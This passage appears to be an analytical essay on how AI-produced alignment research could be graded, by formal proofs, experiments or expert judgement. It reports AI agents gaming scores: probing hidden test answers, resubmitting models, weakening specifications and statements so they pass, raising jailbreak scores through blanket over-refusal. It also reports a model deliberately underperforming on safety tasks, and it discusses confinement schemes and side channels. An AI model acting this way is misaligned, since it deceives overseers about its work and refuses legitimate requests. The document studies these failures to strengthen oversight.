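| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change |

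The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But a language model with 138 billion parameters would be a thousand times the size of VGG-16. The type of network also matters. Language models are transformers, and the competition's two vision transformers had only two or three layers each because their designers had cut them down to make verification feasible. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

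The properties are also far weaker than anything in a formal goal for AI. A proof of local robustness covers only slight variations on one picture, and even this can be hard to achieve. One of the competition's networks, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of them all, its label was both correct and provably robust when each pixel could change by 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

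In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, mainly using the version with 124 million parameters. They let the numbers that represent a prompt's words vary slightly and tried to certify that the model's behaviour would not change. The variations were typically about 3% to 7% of the distance from one word to its nearest neighbour, so a certificate covers one prompt and no other actual text. For results that involve several layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but these certificates rest partly on testing. On the version with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes.

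People also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers. An input very close to the limit may break the rule on one machine and satisfy it on another.

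Vibecheck, the tool in second place, is a good sign for automated research. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude writing the code, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. The organisers gave each tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so in Vibecheck's case they were using formal statements to grade largely AI-written work. But they usually did not know the right answers in advance, so they accepted a tool's result that a property held unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

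### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Proofs might take less computation if people understood how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

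The models' accuracy can be proved by trying all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million of them, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Shorter proofs were possible because Gross's team had found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof that used part of this explanation took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. A proof that used more of it took about 2²¹ operations, some 67 million times fewer than checking every input, but guaranteed only 70%.

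This provides a formal way to grade interpretability research. If two explanations of the same model yield proofs of the same length, a grader can prefer the one whose proof guarantees higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess any explanation of a model's mechanism. However, a proof has to assume that the parts of the model left unexplained combine in the worst possible way. As these parts accumulate across a larger model, the guarantee can soon become worthless.

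Formal methods can also test a narrower claim about a mechanism. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. Attention heads are the parts of the model that select which words to draw on. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 prompts. One behaved as expected on all 60, and they could certify that it would still do so under small changes to the input. The other behaved as expected on 36 and passed the certification on only one. These results are useful to anyone relying on the earlier finding, but somebody still has to decide whether detecting repeated words matters for safety.

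### Turning "harm" into numbers

The competition's two sentence classifiers show what can happen to a human concept when people make it precise enough to verify. One is meant to recognise people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers rephrased each sentence they wanted the classifier to recognise, converted all the versions, and drew the smallest box containing them. The verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

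If each sentence were represented by two numbers instead of 30, three versions of "Are you a robot?" might be at (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). The box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the second. A fourth version at (0.5, 0.6) would be outside the box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. An unrelated sentence could be inside the box, at (0.3, 0.6), and a classifier that met the specification would have to give it the wrong label.

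The proof covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but not the much larger model that turns sentences into the numbers it classifies. How well the box, a region in the space of those numbers, represents a sentence's meaning depends on the larger model and on which versions of the sentence the researchers thought of. This is a reasonable way to build a filter, but the specification describes only the region, so people have to judge whether it matches the concept. Locating diamonds inside an AI's changing model of the world is a similar problem.

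The same words from a language model may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, so a definition of harm based on text alone can't separate the two cases. Defining harm by what happens to people requires a model of the world as well as of the network.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification was very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. He was responding to guaranteed safe AI and to a more sweeping proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wanted powerful hardware to run only programs that come with proofs of safety. Omohundro wrote a long reply.

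Dickson starts from the premise that people prove things about symbols, not about the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. He cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Omohundro answered that people safely use about five million bridges, which engineers design with reliable models and rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows those rules.

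Another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that present standards would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants new standards, with proofs that cover every action available to a defined class of attackers. He also accepted that nobody can rule out physical failures, only put limits on their probability.

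Dickson also considers the worst threats too complicated to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly suggests that a proposal of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

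In Omohundro's solution, a DNA synthesiser would refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority responsible for safety, and engineers would prove that the machine enforces this rule. They would not need a model of the body, because they would be verifying that a sequence is signed rather than that it is harmless. This is much more practical, but experts still have to decide which sequences to sign, and a formal goal can't be used to grade that decision.

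Even with a good model, Dickson continues, people would lack the data to run it. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Omohundro pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that people can prove facts about a system without simulating it. Take a weight of mass *m* on an ideal spring of stiffness *k*, at position *x* and moving at speed *v*. Its energy,

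*H* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2*H*/*k*) from its resting point. Nobody needs to know where it started, only an upper limit on its energy. The same approach works for many engineered systems, but no one has found a comparable law for what a large neural network will do.

Dickson expected AI to improve theorem proving but not to provide the missing models of biology and society until it was far beyond human ability, which would be too late. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge and hoped that rapid progress in proof and in translating informal knowledge into formal language would solve it. The results of autumn 2026 confirmed that he was right about proofs, but they do not refute Dickson, who had doubted that AI could supply the models.

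Dickson's last objection is that users can't tell whether a proof describes the system they are actually using, whether it's a machine in front of them or a chatbot they reach over the internet. Checking would require continual physical inspections. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it, and trustworthy records of how each part was made. These measures could reduce the need for inspections, though users would then depend on the tamper sensors.

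The two disagree more about infrastructure than about neural networks. Omohundro wants to secure software, hardware and institutions against AI attacks, and says detecting bad thoughts in huge networks is not one of the first uses he has in mind.

### Dougherty's layers of defence

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, considers it a straw man to say that the field wants to write specifications of alignment properties and prove that an AI meets them. He thinks a powerful optimiser would exploit any specification of something as vague as human values. He also sees the work on compact proofs as close to a negative result, because such proofs would require far too many resources for the most advanced models.

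Dougherty would verify the software around the model, not the model itself. In one scheme, an AI confined to a secure system can affect the outside world only by submitting programs, each with a proof that the program meets a specification written by the AI's overseers. A checker rejects everything else. The specification may still be wrong, and the AI may find a side channel like the timing leaks in seL4. Dougherty therefore compares formal methods to a slice of Swiss cheese, one layer of protection with holes that other layers have to cover.

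The scheme works best for programs that only calculate an output from an input, such as sorting a list. He concedes that specifying programs with wider effects is much harder. But overseers could use the scheme without knowing the AI's goals, which makes it more realistic than a proof of alignment. As with a verified firewall, though, a proof about the confinement provides little evidence about the model inside.

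### What a formal goal could grade

Most alignment research has a part that a formal goal could grade and a part that people would still have to judge:

| Type of research | What a formal goal could grade | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about an ideal agent | Whether the proof is correct, and whether it needs fewer assumptions or proves more than a rival | Whether the goal is right, and whether real systems resemble the agent |
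| Training method | Any theorem about what the method produces, and limited properties of small networks trained with it | What goal a large network has learned, and how it will behave in new situations |
| Interpretability tool | How much accuracy its explanation can guarantee for a given length of proof, and whether a mechanism survives small changes to the input | Whether the mechanism matters for safety, and whether the unexplained parts are harmless |
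| Evaluation | Whether the test code meets its specification, and what limit on failures follows from the sample | Whether the tests measure the right behaviour and resemble actual use |
| Overall safety assessment | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises and probabilities | Whether the premises are true, how the evidence is related, and which threats are missing |

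## What happens when AI systems work towards a formal statement

The errors in AWS's specifications did no known harm, partly because its programmers were trying to write good code and weren't looking for ways around the rules. If developers grade research by a formal statement, they will probably also have AI systems search for research that satisfies it. These systems may try thousands of candidates and submit whichever passes.

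The fourth premise of formal grading was that proofs can be checked reliably and with little effort. Proof checkers occasionally have flaws, and an AI system that searches hard is more likely to find one than a mathematician who isn't looking. Apart from such flaws, a checker rejects an invalid step no matter how many attempts came before it. But it doesn't protect against errors in the statement itself, so if a few bad designs satisfy the statement, a wide enough search will find them.

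### Choosing the best of many candidates by a flawed score

Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to both benchmarks and formal statements. The version of the law that is useful for grading is that the more candidates a system selects from, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one has been scored wrongly.

Suppose an AI system proposes training methods whose true values are spread evenly between 0 (worthless) and 1 (ideal). The score equals the true value for 999 methods in 1,000. The remaining one is worthless but scores 2 because it exploits a gap in the score. The system submits the method with the highest score.

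| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner exploits the gap | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 2.00 | Almost 0 |

Anyone who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

A pass mark has the same weakness when good candidates are rare. For example, a specification might accept every good design and one in every 1,000 bad designs. If honest engineers submit designs and half are good, 99.9% of the accepted designs will be good. But if an AI system generates 100 million designs for a much harder problem, where only one design in 100,000 is good, the specification will accept 1,000 good designs and about 100,000 bad ones, so only about 1% of the accepted designs will be good.

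An AI system that mostly proposed good designs would do much better, but people wanted a formal standard because they could not assume that a system would do this. Searching for a design that satisfies the formal statement is also harmless if no bad design satisfies it, as with CryptOpt's search for faster cryptographic code.

### Models that learned to promise less

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed something close to this when they trained language models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which the inputs must meet, and postconditions, which the results will then meet. Each model received a program without its specification and had to add one, so it could get past the verifier by writing a specification that guaranteed less.

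The largest model had 14 billion parameters. After it learned from examples, 62.9% of its specifications passed the verifier, and 34.2% were at least as strong as a reference specification. Yan and colleagues then trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct syntax and for passing the verifier. The pass rate rose to 92.6%, but the share at least as strong as the reference rose only to 37.3%. The smallest model's pass rate rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, while its share of these stronger specifications rose from 18.0% to 20.7%.

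Some of the guarantees were empty. For a program that sets up a game board, one specification guaranteed that 11 is greater than 10 and that 789 is greater than 788. Others were relevant but weak. One program looks for a princess, marked "p", in a square grid of *n* rows. The reference specification guaranteed that the program would return a position inside the grid containing a "p". The specification from a model trained on the verifier's verdict guaranteed only that each coordinate would be at least −1 and less than *n*.

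Yan and colleagues improved the results by adding a reward for matching or exceeding the reference. Write *P* and *Q* for the reference's preconditions and postconditions, and *P*′ and *Q*′ for the model's. To earn the reward, the model's specification had to satisfy

*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *P* ⇒ (*Q*′ ⇒ *Q*).

The first condition stops the model from making its task easier by excluding difficult inputs. The second stops it from guaranteeing less for the remaining inputs. With this reward, the largest model's pass rate fell to 85.9%, but 55.3% of its specifications were at least as strong as the reference. For the princess program, a model trained this way also covered the case where the grid has no princess, which the reference omitted.

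They then analysed 115 failures by a smaller model that had trained with the extra reward:

- Sixty specifications (52.2%) were weak. Typically the verifier accepted the specification, but it failed the comparison with the reference.
- Fifty-one (44.3%) were unverifiable, meaning that the verifier could not prove that the program met them. One claimed that a program correctly detects whether all the numbers in a list are different, but the verifier could not establish a fact about the program's loop that the proof needed.
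- Four (3.5%) were trivial. Three promised only "true", and one promised that something equals itself.

The training had already penalised trivial specifications, so their low share suggests that developers can remove the most blatant tricks fairly easily. It does not show that models rarely cheat in this way. Most of the remaining failures that could get past a verifier were specifications that looked serious but did not cover enough. A hurried reviewer is less likely to notice those than a specification that only states that 11 is greater than 10. Unverifiable specifications are much less dangerous to a grader, because the verifier rejects them.

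The comparison with the reference, which Claude had written, could also be unfair. In some of the 60 weak cases, the software that compared the two specifications could not read the result. In another case, involving a program that handled weather data, the model required humidity and pressure to be non-negative. The reference required every value, including humidity, to be at least −273.15, the lowest possible temperature in degrees Celsius. The model's version therefore excluded inputs that the reference allowed, but many people would prefer it. Nobody has a trusted reference for a formal goal, so a grader could not simply copy this reward.

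### Specifications written from English descriptions

Models can also weaken a specification without any reward for doing so. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 303 C functions, asking for everything needed to verify them with VeriFast, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Each request included either an English description of the function's behaviour or one of two formal versions. Of the 2,727 results, 31.4% passed the verifier.

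The models were allowed to edit the preconditions and postconditions, which kept their original meaning in 87% of the results. The models strengthened them in 5%, weakened them in 4% and changed them in other ways in 3%. Of the 116 weakened versions, 114 came from English descriptions, or about one in eight of the results based on English. The other two came from formal input, or about one in 900 of the results based on it.

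The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the low pass rate is a poor guide to what AI could do by late 2026. The difference between English and formal input is more likely to last, because people had trouble with the English too. Two researchers independently judged whether each result matched its input, and they disagreed more than 275 times about results based on English. They attributed these disagreements to ambiguity in the descriptions and settled them by discussion.

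### When a translation compiles but means something else

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof checker such as Lean. If a statement compiles, Lean can interpret it, but the statement may still be false, or it may be true but about something other than the original mathematics.

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, give an example about an imaginary planet, where 7 ligs are worth 4 lags and 9 lags are worth 20 lugs. The task is to show that 80 lugs are worth 63 ligs. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the values of a lig, a lag and a lug, the translation should be

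7*a* = 4*b* and 9*b* = 20*c*, therefore 63*a* = 80*c*.

An incorrect version ended with 80*c* = 63, leaving out the ligs. It compiled without an error.

In this case a prover would soon expose the mistake, because *c* could be any positive number and the conclusion doesn't follow. But suppose the translation had added the assumption that *a* = *b*. The first equation would then force *a* and *b* to be zero, which contradicts the assumption that they are positive. Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from these contradictory assumptions. A system that looks for statements it can prove will therefore tend to keep translations with contradictory assumptions and discard those whose conclusions don't follow.

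FormalAlign is a model that Lu and colleagues trained to detect bad translations. It gives each pair of an English statement and a formal one the score

*V* = (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / 2,

where *V*₁ measures how confidently the model would have predicted the formal statement from the English one, and *V*₂ measures how similar its internal representations of the two are. The translation without the ligs had a high similarity, about 0.94, but a confidence of only about 0.25. Its score was therefore about 0.59, below the 0.7 needed to pass.

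To test FormalAlign, Lu and colleagues mixed each correct translation with 21 faulty ones, which they made by, for instance, changing a number or turning "equal" into "not equal". On basic statements from Lean's mathematical library, 94% of the translations that FormalAlign accepted were correct. On competition problems the figure was 67%, and FormalAlign rejected more than a third of the correct translations.

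These figures imply that the detector accepted only about 1.5% of the faulty translations of competition problems. That would be useful for catching accidental errors, but it offers little protection against an AI system that searches for a faulty translation the detector will accept. If the system submitted 100 faulty translations, and the detector's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 78%.

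Later projects use general-purpose models as judges. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a project to translate research papers on economics and computation into Lean. One AI model, which has not seen the paper, translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the result with the original. A back-translation of the faulty currency problem would end with "80 times the value of a lug is 63", so the missing ligs would be easy to spot.

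By June 2026 the AI judge had approved 290 of the project's 293 statements. People had reviewed only 10 statements, so nobody knows how many of the 290 approvals were right. Garg warns that the same AI agent both translates and judges, so it may repeat its own mistakes. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that agents translating 26 textbooks sometimes weakened statements or definitions to get their work accepted. The team used several layers of review as a result.

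The overall rate of such errors is hard to know because someone has to read each statement to find them. The count of mismatched theorems in OpenAI's October release, for example, doesn't include subtler errors in definitions.

### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

A statement can be exact and correct and still leave a solver more freedom than some people would like. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid such as water:

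∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (how thick it is) and *f* is any outside force on it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in finite time.

The official problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two are about a fluid that fills all of space, and the other two are the same questions for a flow that repeats in every direction. Leaving out some conditions on how quickly things die away at a distance, the first pair is:

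- Smoothness: for every smooth starting flow, if there is no outside force, the flow stays smooth for ever.
- Breakdown: for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth flow continues for ever.

Both statements could be true. A proof of smoothness can ignore outside forces, while a proof of breakdown can use whichever force helps most, so both statements would hold if fluids broke down only when an outside force acted on them.

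In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force pushes it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and Lean checked it. This answered the official problem as Fefferman wrote it, but left open whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes it. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with a lot of AI help, that it can. Their result is stronger because a force of zero is also a smooth force.

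Small changes in the prize problem's wording would have made it a very different task. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, described related work on other fluid equations. Earlier researchers had produced breakdown using forces that were not fully smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had now done so using smooth forces. The prize problem would have been easier if it had allowed rougher forces and harder if it had allowed no force.

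Mathematicians also wanted to learn something from the solution, which neither version of the problem requires. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that they weren't learning much from it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed November's results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, was already readable. The broad strategy of the new Navier–Stokes proof was clear, but somebody still had to write the proof up properly. The strategy was to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. An enormous proof of the Generalized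 Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, existed only in Lean.

The freedom in the Navier–Stokes problem was deliberate, and its statement was short enough that mathematicians could see exactly what OpenAI had proved. A formal goal may leave such freedom by accident. Its writers should look closely at every "there is", because an AI system will choose whatever case is easiest to prove. For instance, an asymptotic guarantee holds after some amount of training but doesn't specify how much.

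### Protecting the statement from the search

Graders can settle the formal statement before an AI system starts searching for a proof. If they keep their own copy of the statement and every definition it uses, and accept only a proof of that copy, the system can't pass by changing the statement or its definitions.

But a complete ban on changes would be too strict. Fan and colleagues point out that people can verify some programs only after strengthening their specifications or changing the code. In Garg's project, a prover limited to the original statements would have been stuck on published results from two papers. One paper stated that a certain variance always decreases, but this needed the extra assumption that a product's chance of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1. If every rating is certain to be good, there is no variance to reduce. The other paper had a bound that seemed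 to be wrong by a factor of two.

Graders could instead let the prover request a change to the statement and have a separate reviewer decide whether to allow it. The reviewer should see the old and new versions side by side, with a proof of how they are related. If the new statement implies the old one, the change loses nothing. If the new statement adds an assumption, the reviewer has to decide whether that assumption is acceptable.

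People also need a practical way to read what they approve. EconCSLib puts each paper's main definitions and theorems in a short file, separate from the proofs. A review page shows each original statement beside its Lean version and the AI's back-translation, and a person records whether they match. For one paper on the prices ride-hailing drivers receive, the Lean code is 142,131 lines long, but the reviewer needs to check only 24 statements.

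Even this can be difficult. To review a theorem that a function is convex, for example, the reviewer has to trust or check the library's definition of "convex". Garg admits to being unsure whether the project's definition of a standard method for choosing between uncertain options is exactly right. Definitions of harm or deception would be even harder to check.

It also helps if the people or systems that write a statement don't have to prove it. The models in *Re:Form* were rewarded when the verifier accepted specifications they had written, so they had a reason to choose easy ones. Graders could have one team write the goal and another prove that methods meet it. Before the graders finalise the goal, a third team could use AI to search for bad designs that satisfy it, and earn a reward for each one. But someone has to recognise that a design is bad, and copies of the same model may all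 miss the same fault, so the third team should include people and models from different developers.

Finally, graders should ask how many candidates an AI system tried before it submitted one. In the earlier table, a winner chosen from 10 methods deserved far more trust than one chosen from 10,000, even though the winner from 10 had a lower score. Graders could also inspect a random sample of the accepted candidates. In the pass-mark example, only 1% of the accepted designs were good, so an inspector who could tell good designs from bad ones would probably discover the problem after checking just one.

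## Grading by experiment or by expert judgement instead

In 2026 hardly anyone grades AI-produced alignment research against a formal goal. Researchers usually run an experiment and look at a score, or ask experienced colleagues what they think. These methods also need validity, coverage, resolution and resistance to being optimised against.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a larger language model learns from the answers of a small one, which are often wrong. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for a more knowledgeable AI. The agents had to find a way to train the larger model on these answers so that it does as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

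*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the usual score, performance gap recovered (PGR), to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the accuracy of the weak model, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75.

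The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. With the invented accuracies above, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but it matters more for comparing people with agents than for grading the method.

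It matters more whether a method works on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 for the best method on checking mathematics, but only 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. Wen's team also tried one of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been noise. The team suspects that this was partly because it used a simple way of getting the model's opinions.

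PGR has good resolution when the gap between teacher and ceiling is large, but if the gap is only two points, a random error of one point changes the score by 0.5. A high PGR also doesn't rule out a better alternative. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a mathematical study of this kind of training, compares the student with a strong model trained on whatever correct answers are available. In the example, if that second model were right 78% of the time, it would be preferable to the student with the PGR of 0.75.

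Coverage is a bigger problem. Researchers need correct answers to calculate both the ceiling and the student's accuracy, so they can use PGR only on questions that people can already answer, although the method is meant for questions that people can't. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* counts weak-to-strong training among the areas where PGR has made progress measurable, but reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on them.

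The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 points, each corrected answer raises the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to show that the new answer is right.

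Wen's team disqualified the entries it caught but had not predicted these tricks. A separate test with harder questions did not always expose the tricks, because they sometimes worked there too. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

### Ten faults and 1,601 attempted repairs

Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider target in August 2026. Their ten faults were:

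- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak";
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success, known as reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

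For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for a training method for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing its results. A monitor compared the paper with the code. The agent then trained a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

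The score for one benchmark is the share of "safety headroom" that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is perfect. If a method raises honesty from 0.6 to 0.9, it closes 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the headroom. Unlike PGR, this formula compares the model with perfection and not with the best that training on correct answers could achieve.

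Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three results. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If a method brings no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen's team then tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the conversation. The trained models behaved better for almost every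 fault and conversation length.

The team also collected 30 proposals from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The proposals covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting fresh agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

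Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the headroom for deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human figure is an average over six proposals, and the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

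### What the benchmark scores missed

Several of the study's tests show how much a score's validity depends on the choice of benchmarks. When agents tried to improve results on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of its headroom. On two related benchmarks that they had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the headroom, meaning that results on the second got worse. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on one benchmark, and on average their winning methods had almost no effect on the others.

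Some methods raised the jailbreak score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, much as an agent can meet the stop-button rule by never starting. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. At worst, models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The scores also distinguished poorly between the better methods. For deception, the original model scored 7.5 on Petri's scale, where 10 is worst. A method in the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4 and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. For hidden instructions, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two faults and can't say why the gains levelled off. The benchmarks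 may have stopped providing useful information, or small models may not be able to get much safer with half an hour of training.

The check on general ability was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the check had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. It did not measure most other abilities.

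A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from the 39 attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Scores can also be misleadingly low. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Deliberate underperformance would also be a problem for formal grading, because a prover could leave a claim open even though it knew the proof.

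In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The training closed 65% of the headroom in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The result also covers only the ten faults.

Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. Agents also can't work this way on a fault that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Within these limits, the study is good evidence. Unlike a proof about an idealised agent, it shows that a particular method changed the behaviour of real networks, including in some situations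 the agents had not prepared for.

### How often experts agree

Many research questions have no benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

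To estimate agreement, Baig's team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before the discussions, these preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps only strongly confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. It has 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the estimate is 83%.

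Agreement is not the same as being right, but a simple model connects the two. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 0.87, and agreement of 53% implies that it is about 0.62. Experts who share a mistaken theory can agree much more often than this while being wrong. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing.

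The higher figure also applies only to easy cases. The *TASTE* paper counts 353 post-discussion comparisons between proposals written for the same question. Only 65 were made with strong confidence, and 19 of those had a gap of at least two points. Experts can judge almost any research, but here they agreed reliably on only about 5% of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to work out why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of the experts had misread the proposal, which more time might prevent. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Another 21% arose because the experts weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can show which weighting is right.

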